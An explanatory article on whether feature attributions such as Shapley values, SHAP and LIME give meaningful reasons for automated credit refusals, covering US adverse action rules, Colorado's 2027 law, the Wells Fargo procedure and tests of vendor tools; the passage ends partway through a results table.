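# Do attributions to input features give people and regulators meaningful reasons for AI decisions?

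## What it means to link an AI output to its inputs

Many lenders use a statistical model to help them decide on loan applications. The model takes a record of the applicant (income, existing debts, late payments and so on) and returns a number, usually the estimated chance that the applicant will fail to repay. If the number is above a threshold, the lender refuses the loan. The applicant will then want to know why, and the law often requires an answer. US lenders must state the principal reasons for a refusal, and EU law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions.

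With a simple points table, a clerk can explain a decision against an applicant by finding the items that lost the applicant the most points. Newer models combine their inputs in ways that nobody can follow by eye. For these models, *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposes a calculation that divides the applicant's excess risk among the inputs. The lender, Wells Fargo in this case, can then give the inputs with the largest shares as its reasons. Whether these shares are reasons for the decision depends first on what they measure.

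A *feature* is one input that the system uses, such as income, the number of late payments, or a word or passage in a text. A *feature attribution* gives each feature a number for how much it moved one output up or down. To work out how much a low income added to an applicant's risk estimate, someone must decide which income to compare it with. The comparison case is called the *reference*, or baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that every method whose numbers add up to a total needs a reference, whether or not its users chose one knowingly. The total is the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for the reference.

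### A worked example

Suppose a model uses only two features, income and debt, and produces these risk points:

| | Low debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|
| Normal income | 0 | 20 |
| Low income | 10 | 50 |

The lender refuses anyone with a risk score above 40, so it refuses our applicant, who has a low income and high debt and scores 50. The reference is an approved applicant with a normal income, low debt and a score of 0, which leaves 50 points to explain. Low income alone adds 10 points and high debt alone adds 20. The other 20 appear only when the two occur together, presumably because high debt is harder to carry on a low income. It is not obvious which feature those 20 points should be attributed to.

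The usual solution is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a rule for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. The method switches the features from their reference values to the applicant's values, one at a time, and measures how much the output changes at each switch. These changes depend on the order of the switches, so a feature's Shapley value is the average change it produces across all possible orders.

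Two features can switch in two orders. If income switches first, the risk rises from 0 to 10, then to 50 when debt switches, so income gets 10 and debt gets 40. If debt switches first, the risk rises from 0 to 20, then to 50 when income switches, so debt gets 20 and income gets 30. Averaged over the two orders, income gets 20 and debt gets 30. These add up to 50, and debt is the leading reason.

For any number of features $d$, let $N$ be the set of all of them, and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when the features in the set $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's values. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

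$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the output when feature $i$ switches after the features in $S$ have switched. The fraction is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. For income in the example, $S$ is either empty or contains debt, each with weight one half, so the formula gives ½(10 − 0) + ½(50 − 20) = 20, as before.

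Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with four attractive properties: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never makes a difference gets nothing, and a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of their shares in each. Much of the method's authority comes from this proof, but the proof assumes a given $v$, which the person computing the attribution has to supply. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that different ways of supplying $v$ produce such different results that the uniqueness theorem loses its meaning for model explanation.

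Changing only the reference can change the leading reason. The same applicant can be compared with a different approved applicant, who has a normal income and the same high debt. That person's risk is 20, well below 40, which leaves 30 points to explain. Debt is the same in both records, so switching it has no effect, and income gets all 30 points. The leading reason is now income instead of debt, although the applicant and the model haven't changed.

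Both calculations are correct. Asking "why was I refused, when a person with few debts was not?" is different from asking "why was I refused, when a person with my debts was not?" Answers to such questions are *contrastive* explanations, which address why one thing happened rather than another. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, recommend treating attributions as contrastive explanations, and trace the differences between existing Shapley methods to the references each method uses.

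Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same reversal as in the two-feature table above in a simulation built to resemble credit bureau records. Their applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue payment) and was using 53 percent of their revolving credit, such as credit cards. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of applicants who had only just passed, delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. When the comparison was with passing applicants who had more similar payment histories and used 27 percent of their revolving credit on average, revolving credit use contributed most. As in the table, a feature contributes less to the gap when the comparison cases have it too. This is only one simulated applicant, so it doesn't indicate how often lenders would encounter such reversals.

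A lender can rarely avoid the choice by picking a neutral reference. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data, such as a credit file, rarely contain one, and that zero, the mean and the median can each lead to a different attribution. Another option is the average of the model's outputs over all applicants, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) observes that there may be no possible applicant who would receive that average output, so it is odd to explain a refusal by contrast with it. Nair and colleagues list several alternatives for lenders, including a profile built from typical values and the approvable profile nearest to the refused applicant. They leave the choice open because their arithmetic works with any of them.

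### How software estimates attributions

The hand calculation needed four outputs from the model. Each further feature doubles that number, so twenty features require more than a million. Software therefore uses shortcuts. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best known, *SHAP*, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values for machine-learning models. One version, KernelSHAP, samples combinations of features, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. The regression's coefficients approximate the Shapley values. Another version, TreeSHAP, works on models made from many decision trees and can use their branching structure to compute the values exactly.

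These tools also need a rule for leaving a feature out. The hand calculation replaced it with the reference's value. Some versions of SHAP average instead over the people in the data who resemble the applicant on the features already included. This avoids implausible combinations, such as a tiny income with an enormous mortgage, but it can give credit to features the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi construct a model that squares one feature, *y*, and ignores another, *x*. In their data a record with both equal to 5 is very rare, and all other records have *x* equal to 1 and *y* equal to 1 or 2. For the rare record the output is 25, about 22.5 above average, and the method credits half of that difference to *x* because knowing that *x* is 5 is enough to identify the record. They note that in a fairness review this could lead people to believe that a model relies on a feature it does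 not use.

*LIME* instead makes slightly altered copies of the applicant's case, collects the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's coefficients serve as the explanation and describe how the output changes for cases similar to the applicant's. Nair and colleagues object that this will not explain a refusal when the approved reference case is far from the applicant's and a straight line fits the model's output poorly between the two.

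Gradient methods start from the slope of the output with respect to each feature. Integrated Gradients averages each feature's slope along a straight line from the reference to the applicant, then multiplies that average by the change in that feature. It needs a model with well-defined slopes, which excludes the tree-based models common in credit scoring. It also needs a reference. Sarpong and Commey apply it to a model that multiplies two features, each equal to 1. Each feature gets half the credit when both have a reference value of 0, but changing the first feature's reference value to 1 gives the second all the credit.

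A *counterfactual explanation* identifies a change in the inputs that would have produced a different decision, without assigning each input a share. For the applicant above, a normal income would have lowered the risk to 20, and a low debt would have lowered it to 10. Either would have secured the loan, so both counterfactual explanations are true. Software usually looks for the smallest change, but Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, doubt that there is a sensible general way to measure the size of a change. Such a measure would have to specify how many dollars of debt are equivalent to one more year in the same job.

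Lenders can also use a *readable model*, one simple enough that people can read each input's contribution directly from it. The standard example is a points table. *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), also lists small decision trees and models that sum a separate curve for each feature. If the two risks in the example had added up to 30, with no extra penalty for the combination, income would have received 10 and debt 20 in either order, with nothing to average. A reference would still be necessary, because debt would again have received nothing if the comparison had been with an approved applicant who had the same debt.

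### Features in text, and reasons that a model writes

Unlike a credit file, a letter or case file isn't already divided into features, so the person computing an attribution has to decide how to divide it. *Shapley in Context* (2026) treats single words such as "strong" or whole phrases as the features behind a sentiment score for financial text. In *CafGa*, Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) show how much this choice can matter. They asked a language model, GPT-4o mini, whether to recommend a restaurant that served only steak tartare to a customer who would not eat raw meat, and the model correctly advised against it. Their tool removes pieces of the text, queries the model ten times about each altered version, and records how often the answer is no.

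With whole sentences as features, the two most important sentences contained the relevant facts, but it was unclear whether the model had used the fact that tartare was the *only* dish. When the user split the sentences into phrases, the attribution picked out the necessary facts, and its score on a test that removes and restores the top-ranked pieces rose from 0.77 to 0.96. If the output is a long text, someone has to divide it too. *TokenShapley* (2025) links each token (a word or part of a word) in an answer to the source tokens that contributed most to it.

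Language models add a complication because, unlike scoring models, they can be asked for their reasons. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) computes SHAP values for language models that classify financial records, by running each model repeatedly on altered inputs and recording what happens to its output. In a separate prompt, the study asks the models whether a given feature has a positive, neutral or negative impact, and why. The stated reason is itself generated text, and nothing in the way a model produces it guarantees that it will match the SHAP values. Boyle and colleagues warn that such self-explanations often lack fidelity.

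How accurately an explanation represents what the model did with a particular input is usually called its *faithfulness*. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that requiring faithfulness is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims. One reader may take a list of attributions as a ranking of features, another as a prediction of how far the score would fall if a feature changed. In the example, debt received 30 points against the first reference, but lowering the debt alone would cut the applicant's risk by 40. The figure is therefore correct as debt's share of the 50 points but wrong as a prediction of what lowering the debt would do.

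### What a reason may be for

Even if an attribution is faithful in the sense its makers intended, its usefulness depends on what the person receiving it wants to do.

The most familiar aim is *recourse*, which is information that lets people who accept a refusal change their situation and get a different decision later. Against the second reference, the attributions were income 30 and debt 0. An applicant who used them to decide what to change would ignore the debt, although paying it down is the single change that would lower the risk most. Shanklin and colleagues give a case in which the reference does not cause the problem. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, and neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a letter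 with room for two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, even though correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would have lowered the score by the full 4.

Ranking features by what happens when each one changes alone can also miss the factors behind a lender's decision. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a penalty applies if *either* of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one doesn't remove the penalty, so this ranking would credit neither. A simpler problem is that nobody can change some features, such as age.

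*Contestation* means challenging a past decision as mistaken in order to have it reversed. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes it from recourse by what the applicant believes. An applicant who contests a decision believes it was wrong, whereas one who seeks recourse believes it was right. If the high debt in the file belongs to somebody else with a similar name, the attribution of 0 to debt gives the applicant no reason to check that entry. The attribution of 30 at least draws attention to it, but that attribution accurately describes what the model did with the recorded figure whether or not the figure is true.

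An attribution can also look suspicious without proving anything about the case it explains. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a LIME explanation in which asking for a *larger* loan improves the chance of approval. That may well be a sign that the model is wrong about some similar applicants, but it doesn't prove that the model is wrong about this one. People who want to contest a decision also can't rely on explanations designed for recourse. Huang and Grote point out that a discrimination challenge depends on features such as race or gender, which a person mostly can't change easily, whereas useful advice has to concern features the person can change. They conclude that no single counterfactual explanation can be expected to serve both purposes. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who popularized such explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), had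 hoped they would also help people contest decisions.

A third aim is *justification*, showing that the decision was legitimate. Authors use the word in two ways. Huang and Grote apply it to the model as a whole, asking whether it is reliable and fair enough for anyone to use on this population. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, wants a justification for the individual refusal that includes the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adopts a distinction between describing how a decision arose and giving reasons that make it acceptable, which fits both uses.

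On either understanding, the attribution of 30 points to income has no bearing on the main questions, which are whether 40 is a defensible threshold and whether a low income should count for so much. Górski compares the demand for technical detail to asking a judge for a record of firing neurons instead of a reasoned judgment. That goes a little too far, since an attribution can at least undermine a justification. If a large share of the risk were attributed to a feature that the law forbids lenders to consider, the lender would have to explain why. A list of permitted features is much weaker evidence in the lender's favor, because a permitted feature may be a proxy for a forbidden one, as a postcode can be for race.

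Finally, *supervision* is the work of the authorities who check that banks and other lenders manage their models properly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish local explanations, which concern a single output, from global ones, which concern a model's general behavior. Customers mostly want local explanations, while developers, validators and regulators mostly want global ones. A supervisor has to judge whether a model is sound, suits its purpose and keeps working when conditions change. If the model in the example badly overestimated the risk of everyone with a low income, its attributions for each refused applicant could still be faithful. The supervisor would have to compare the model's estimates with actual defaults to find the error.

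## A US loan refusal: choosing the reasons for the letter

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. The Act forbids discrimination in lending, and federal rules called Regulation B put it into practice. Section 1002.9 of those rules governs the *adverse action notice*, the letter a lender sends when it refuses a loan, closes an account, worsens its terms or declines to raise a credit limit. The letter must either give the lender's specific reasons or tell applicants they have a right to obtain them.

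Shanklin and colleagues find two purposes in the history of the law. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they knew they would have to explain their refusals. It also wanted refused applicants to learn where they had fallen short, so they could improve their position or correct a mistake in their file. One letter therefore has to help with both recourse and contestation, and be accurate enough to expose a lender that refuses people on forbidden grounds.

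### What the letter must contain

The official commentary on Regulation B, which explains how lenders should apply it, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a letter can give "length of credit history" as a reason without adding that the history was too short.

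The commentary leaves lenders free to choose a method for finding the principal reasons, but it gives two examples. In both, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. The first method uses the average among applicants whose total was at or slightly above the passing score, and the second uses the average among all applicants. The two can disagree. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least 100 points and refuses an applicant who has 85:

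| | Applicant | Average, just passing | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| Use of available credit | 20 | 35 | 40 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 37 | 40 |
| Total | 85 | 102 | 135 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 15 points for use of available credit when compared with the average for people who just passed, but 30 points for payment history when compared with the average for all applicants. In this example, people who just pass also tend to have poor payment histories, so the applicant's history hardly stands out among them. Both methods are feature attributions that use an average instead of a single reference applicant, and the commentary allows either.

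Both methods also assume that each factor has its own points, which is no longer true of many models. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, said in circulars in 2022 and 2023 that lenders using complex algorithms had the same duty to give accurate reasons as other lenders. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with other guidance, but lenders still have this duty because it comes from the Act and the regulation.

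A further rule of April 2026 also left the notification requirements unchanged. It removed the *effects test*, under which a neutral policy could count as discrimination if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. Lenders still may not treat an applicant worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the letters mainly serve to deter this direct discrimination, so the case for accurate letters remains.

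### What Colorado adds in 2027

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* will impose further duties from January 1, 2027. It replaces an earlier state AI law that never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The new law covers lending, employment, housing, insurance, health care and several other fields. It applies when the output of an automated system is more than a minor factor in a decision and affects the outcome.

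Within 30 days of an unfavorable decision, the company must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also offer a simple way to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data that went into it. Finally, it must explain that people can have incorrect data about them corrected, except for scores and predictions, and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision where that is commercially reasonable.

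The disclosures required by Colorado's statute don't include the factors that counted most. The statute refers to "principal factors" in its definition of human review, which says the reviewer must have enough information to understand them, look at the underlying evidence, and have the authority to overturn the decision. A Colorado reviewer therefore has a use for attributions even where the company doesn't have to show them to the applicant.

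Lenders that send the federal letter can skip a separate Colorado letter only if the federal one contains everything that Colorado requires. A list of principal reasons would not be enough, because it leaves out the role of the automated system and the right to human review. Colorado's Department of Law has adopted detailed rules, which also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

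The attorney general enforces the law, and individuals cannot sue under it. While the rules were still in draft, the department told businesses that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the statement doesn't bind the department and gives companies nothing concrete to plan around.

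### The Wells Fargo procedure

Neither the federal commentary nor Colorado's statute specifies how a lender should extract reasons from a model that has no points table. Nair and colleagues developed a procedure for this at Wells Fargo, and the bank later applied to patent it. Shanklin and colleagues chose this procedure for their case study because the several vendors that offer tools for the same job publish less about how their tools work.

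The lender first groups its features into factors it can name in a letter. It then chooses an approved reference and repeats the calculation from the income and debt example, switching whole groups of features instead of single ones. The results are *baseline Shapley values*, and the lender gives the factors with the largest values as its reasons.

The bank's version divides up a difference in log-odds instead of a difference in probability. The odds of default are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Lenders usually fit their models on this scale, where the effects of different features are more likely to be additive.

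Nair and colleagues demonstrated the procedure on 50,000 simulated credit card customers. They took each feature's range from credit bureau data and simulated how the features related to one another and to default. The ten features included the age of the oldest account, balances, the share of accounts with more than half the credit used, late payments, and recent inquiries (checks of a person's credit record when they apply for credit). They trained a neural network to estimate the chance of default within 18 months and set the approval cutoff at 25 percent.

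As the reference, they used a favorable profile built from the 75th percentile of each feature, with no late payments, no recent inquiries and a 1.6 percent risk of default. They explained two refusals against it. The first applicant had a 29.4 percent risk, a fairly short credit history and several recent inquiries. The second had an 85.8 percent risk and several overdue accounts. The contributions, in log-odds, were:

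| Factor | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Age of credit history | 1.925 (59.4%) | 1.785 (30.2%) |
| Inquiries | 1.173 (36.2%) | 0 |
| Late payments | 0 | 4.476 (75.7%) |
| Balances | 0.126 (3.9%) | −0.328 (−5.5%) |
| Use of available credit | 0.018 (0.5%) | −0.018 (−0.3%) |

The first letter would name credit age and inquiries, and the second would name late payments and credit age. Negative numbers mark factors on which the model rated the applicant less risky than the reference.

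Grouping the features changes which reasons appear in the letter. When Nair and colleagues treated the ten features separately, the second applicant's two largest contributions came from the number of accounts at least 30 days overdue (31.3 percent) and the total amount overdue (28.9 percent). A letter with room for two reasons would have mentioned late payments twice and left out credit age. Grouping also avoids some unrealistic calculations, such as one for a person who has overdue accounts but owes nothing on them. The training data contains no such combinations, so the model's output for them is unreliable.

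A lender can't get the group's value by adding up the values of its features. For the second applicant, the separate values of the three late-payment features add up to 4.546, while the group's value is 4.476. The difference is small here, but Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the two figures generally differ, so standard TreeSHAP output for single features can't replace computing the group values directly. Direct computation takes little computing power when there are few groups. Five groups need only 32 model outputs, compared with 1,024 for ten separate features.

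Nair and colleagues also set conditions for the model. For instance, the estimated risk should never fall when an applicant has more late payments, because a letter could not sensibly explain a refusal that depended on such a pattern. They built this constraint into their network for six of the ten features, and it did not reduce accuracy. Among customers not used in training, the constrained network ranked a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter 79.7 percent of the time, compared with 78.7 percent for an unconstrained network.

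Nair and colleagues also want the estimated risk to change smoothly, because they doubt that anyone could justify to an applicant why two almost identical people received clearly different estimates. This can happen with models built from decision trees and with traditional points tables that sort incomes or balances into bands, because their estimates change in steps. The objection has some force, but even with a smooth model, two almost identical people can receive different decisions if the lender has a fixed approval line.

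### Accurate by which test?

The commentary requires the reasons to be accurate, so a lender needs a way to check them. Researchers have proposed many tests of faithfulness, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that three well-known ones can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. *Infidelity* measures how badly the attributions predict how the output changes when inputs change. *Sufficiency* measures how much the output falls when only the top-ranked features are kept, and *comprehensiveness* measures how much it falls when those features are removed.

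Their proof uses a small invented model with four features, A to D, and an output of 20 for the case in question. Removing a single feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1 respectively. They compare three possible explanations of this one output:

| Attributions to A, B, C, D | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
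| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one test. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features, A and B, produce an output of only 1 on their own. The third is the worst at predicting the effects of single removals, but removing its top two features, C and D, eliminates almost all of the output.

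The tests check different claims, so the difference between their results is not a measurement error, and more data would not settle it. Sufficiency checks the claim "these factors were enough for a refusal", and comprehensiveness checks "without these factors the risk would have been much lower". Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of test has to depend on the purpose of the explanation.

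They then identify the test that the Wells Fargo procedure implicitly uses. The lender replaces various groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values and records how far the risk falls. A letter scores well if the risk tends to fall further when the replaced group contains more of the factors the letter names. With suitable weights on the groups, the best-scoring letter is always the one that names the factors with the largest baseline Shapley values. The procedure therefore cannot fail this test, so a perfect score is no independent evidence that a lender's letters are right. The lender would still have to defend the test's choice of reference and its way of dividing effects that several factors produce together.

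### The choice of reference

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should lie close to the approval line. The letter explains why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, so the relevant standard is the one the applicant failed to meet. The letter also has to show applicants where they fell short, and a comparison with an unusually good customer does this poorly. The first example method in the commentary supports this view because it uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score, but the second does not, because it uses all applicants. The regulation therefore gives lenders a good reason to choose a reference near the line but does not require it.

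The first applicant in the Wells Fargo demonstration is at −0.88 on the log-odds scale, where the approval line of 25 percent is at −1.10 and the reference is at −4.12. The applicant missed approval by 0.22, but the attributions explain the full gap of 3.24 between the applicant and the reference. About 93 percent of that gap is the difference between an excellent applicant and a barely acceptable one, which has little to do with why this applicant was refused.

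Inquiries contributed 1.17, more than five times the shortfall. Nair and colleagues found notable interactions only between features of the same kind, such as two measures of debt, so removing the inquiries would probably have been enough for approval. The letter would still list credit age first, and an applicant can fix a short credit history only by waiting.

One alternative that Nair and colleagues list, the nearest approvable profile, does lie on the line. They consider it the best choice from the applicant's point of view because it shows the smallest change that would lead to approval. A variant moves only the features that people can change most easily. But they say that the line is estimated from data, so its exact position is uncertain, and that a reference that differs between applicants is harder to explain to customers.

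Even near the cutoff, there are many possible references. Sudjianto and Burakov tested two ways of choosing them in their simulation of credit bureau records, with a model that refused the riskiest 20 percent of applicants. Both methods compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. One picked the 50 at random. The other picked those whom the model's decision trees sorted most similarly to the applicant, so they tended to resemble the applicant in the features that affected the model's predictions.

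Switching from the first group to the second changed the leading factor for 32 percent of refused applicants. The most common change, for 11 percent, was from late payments to revolving credit. Errors in the model mattered much less. When Sudjianto and Burakov kept the comparison group fixed and replaced the model's estimates with the true risks in the simulation, the leading factor changed for 7 percent of applicants. A lender could therefore change more letters by switching to another group of equally marginal customers than by improving its model considerably.

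An accurate reason can also mislead, as it could for the applicant described earlier, who had a recent serious delinquency and 53 percent credit use. When this applicant was compared with the random group, the second-largest contribution, 0.40, came from the age of the credit file. The oldest account was more than 24 years old. In the simulation, a young file *lowers* the risk of people who use much of their available credit, so the long history counted against the applicant. Sudjianto and Burakov built in this pattern on purpose and don't claim that real lending data contain it. But if a letter gave "length of credit history" as its second reason, it would be accurate about the model, and almost any reader would think the history was too short. The lender wouldn't have to correct that impression, because the commentary doesn't require it to say in which direction a factor counted.

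A lender also has to decide how to describe a factor that covers several features. Sudjianto and Burakov treat the credit limit, the balance and the percentage used as one factor, since any two of them determine the third. If this factor contributes heavily to a refusal, the lender still has to choose whether the letter should mention a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the available credit. They suggest looking at how the applicant differs from the comparison group. This applicant's balance was about twice the average for the more similar group, while the limit was close to that group's average, which suggests heavy use is the natural description.

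### Factors that act together

Even with an ideal reference, the lender has to decide how to treat two factors that raise the risk only in combination. In the earlier example from Shanklin and colleagues, the letter listed late payments, which added 3 to the applicant's log-odds, and inquiries, which added 2.5. It left out a short credit history and heavy credit use, which together added 4.

Suppose that this applicant is 3.5 above the approval line. Reducing the credit use would remove the full 4 and secure the loan, but dealing with only the late payments or only the inquiries would not be enough. The letter lists the late payments and the inquiries but omits the credit use, so the applicant doesn't learn which single change would work. If the credit bureau had overstated the applicant's credit use, the letter would also give the applicant no reason to check that figure.

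Whether the letter breaks the rule against leaving out a principal reason depends on what makes a reason principal. If it is a factor's share of the responsibility for the gap, the letter is correct. Shanklin and colleagues see a sound argument for this reading, because splitting joint effects avoids counting the same 4 points twice, but they find nothing in the regulation that requires it. The letter doesn't report amounts, so the applicant gains nothing from their adding up to the right total. The letter is also meant to educate the applicant, which is a reason to list the factors whose correction would help most, and those are the two it omits.

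Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would correct this letter but make others worse. When either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty and both are present, changing one alone has no effect, so neither gets credit. The Shapley calculation would split the penalty between them, which at least gives both some weight. Shanklin and colleagues therefore offer no replacement rule. They ask lenders who use the Shapley ranking to explain why dividing responsibility among factors should determine which reasons people receive.

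Grouping features can also change the result. If the lender treated credit history and credit use as one factor, that factor would receive the whole 4 and come first on the list. Nair and colleagues group features because they are correlated and measure much the same thing, not because they are harmful in combination. A lender could still defend such a group, but the letter would be useful only if it named both parts.

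### What a factor adds to the risk estimate

An applicant might expect the main reasons to be the facts that are most informative about the chance of default. How informative a fact is differs from its share of the score gap, and Sudjianto and Burakov set out to measure it separately. Sudjianto had also helped develop the Wells Fargo procedure.

They start from *weight of evidence*, a standard tool for building points tables. For a category such as "more than 80 percent of available credit in use", it is the logarithm of the category's share among defaulters divided by its share among non-defaulters. Everyone in the category gets the same value, whether they have paid reliably for fifteen years or have fallen behind on several accounts. *Conditional* weight of evidence takes the rest of the person's record into account. If $x$ is the full record and $x_{-j}$ is the record without factor $j$,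 then

$$W_j(x)=\operatorname{logit}P(\text{default}\mid x)-\operatorname{logit}P(\text{default}\mid x_{-j})$$

where $\operatorname{logit}$ converts a probability to log-odds. Suppose that 10 percent of people with the same late payments, inquiries and other details as an applicant default, and that the figure rises to 20 percent once the lender also takes the applicant's revolving credit into account. The odds rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. The logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81, so revolving credit adds 0.81 units of evidence.

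Sudjianto and Burakov say that the formula's result is not an adverse action reason, because the formula contains no approved applicant. It measures what a factor adds to the lender's knowledge of one person's risk, whereas the letter has to explain the difference between that person's score and a passing one. For the applicant with 53 percent credit use, revolving credit contributed −0.07 when compared with the random group of near-passing people, who used as much of their credit on average. Yet its conditional weight of evidence was 1.05, which is substantial evidence of higher risk.

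The two quantities also differ on average. Among refused applicants in the simulation, late payments contributed 0.85 to the score gap but added only 0.47 units of evidence once the rest of the record was known. For revolving credit, the figures were 0.42 and 0.19. The factors carry some of the same information, because the same financial trouble tends to produce late payments, high balances and new credit applications.

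In a set of 9,443 real records of applicants for home equity credit lines, the figures were much closer, at 0.37 and 0.30 for late payments and 0.36 and 0.33 for revolving credit. The true risks behind real records are unknown, so Sudjianto and Burakov could not check these estimates as they had checked the simulated ones. A lender would also normally learn only whether the people it approved repaid. In the simulation, restricting the comparison to approved customers raised the evidence for refused applicants by an average of 0.54 for revolving credit and 0.74 for late payments.

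A letter based on conditional evidence could omit a late payment because two entries in the file record it. Each entry adds nothing once the other is known, so both score 0. Averaging over all the orders in which the lender could learn the facts, as in a Shapley calculation, solves this problem by giving each entry half the credit. But averaging can also give credit to a factor that has no direct effect on default. When Sudjianto and Burakov removed the direct effect of installment debt from their simulation, the average evidence from that debt for refused applicants fell only from 0.129 to 0.116, because people in financial trouble still tended to have more of it. A lender that used these averages could name installment debt in a letter even though its model gave the factor no weight, and the commentary allows only factors that the system scored.

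Conditional evidence is more useful to the lender's analysts, who can compare it with the attributions before the lender sends a letter. For the applicant with the 24-year credit history, the age of the file contributed 0.40 to the score gap but added only 0.04 units of evidence about default. An analyst who saw both figures would have grounds to question the model or the comparison group. If the lender kept the same model and comparison group, and its method made the age of the file a principal reason for the score, the letter would still have to include that reason.

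## A test of the explanation tools that lenders buy

The Wells Fargo procedure always passes the test it implicitly uses, so a lender that wants evidence for its reasons needs a test that its method could fail. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports two such tests of tools that companies sell to lenders. FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies financial technology, carried out the work with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school. Its funders included JPMorgan Chase and a Mastercard foundation.

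The results are the best evidence that feature attributions can find true reasons for a refusal. The most successful tools identified features that mattered to the model even when it used hundreds of them, but some did hardly better than picking features at random.

### The models and the tools

The researchers used credit bureau records of more than 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. They trained models on about half of the records to predict serious credit card trouble or bankruptcy within two years. Two simple models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 features. The two complex models, which used 652 features, were a larger neural network and a model built with XGBoost, a popular program that combines many decision trees. The XGBoost model ranked a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter 87 percent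 of the time, compared with 82 percent for the logistic regression.

The researchers then picked 3,000 people to whom the XGBoost model gave more than a 10 percent chance of default, and treated them as refused. For each person and each model, the tools listed the four features that best explained the refusal, because refusal letters typically give up to four reasons. Five companies supplied answers, and the researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

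Six of these nine tools used SHAP. Four of the six named the features with the largest positive contributions, meaning those that raised the applicant's risk most. The other two named the features with the largest contributions in either direction, so a letter can present a strength as a reason for refusal. In the Wells Fargo demonstration, the second applicant's balances contributed −0.328, the third-largest contribution regardless of sign. A letter giving three reasons under this rule would have listed the balances, even though they lowered the applicant's risk.

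### Two ways to check the named features

The first test pairs the refused applicant with a neighbor, another applicant whose values on the four named features are as close as possible. If those features explain the refusal, the model should usually refuse the neighbor too.

The second test changes the four features and records how far the estimated risk falls. Numerical features move one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between applicants) in the favorable direction, within the range found in the data. In the main version, yes-or-no features always flip and categories change at random, so some changes can raise the estimated risk. A stricter version without unfavorable changes gave similar results.

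As a benchmark, the researchers ran both tests on four randomly chosen features. The averages were:

| Model and tool | Neighbors accepted | Change in estimated risk | Applicants accepted after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex: SHAP, largest positive values | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| Complex: LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Complex: random features | 33% | 0 points | 2% |
| Logistic: SHAP, largest positive values | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
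| Logistic: LIME | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
| Logistic: random features | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

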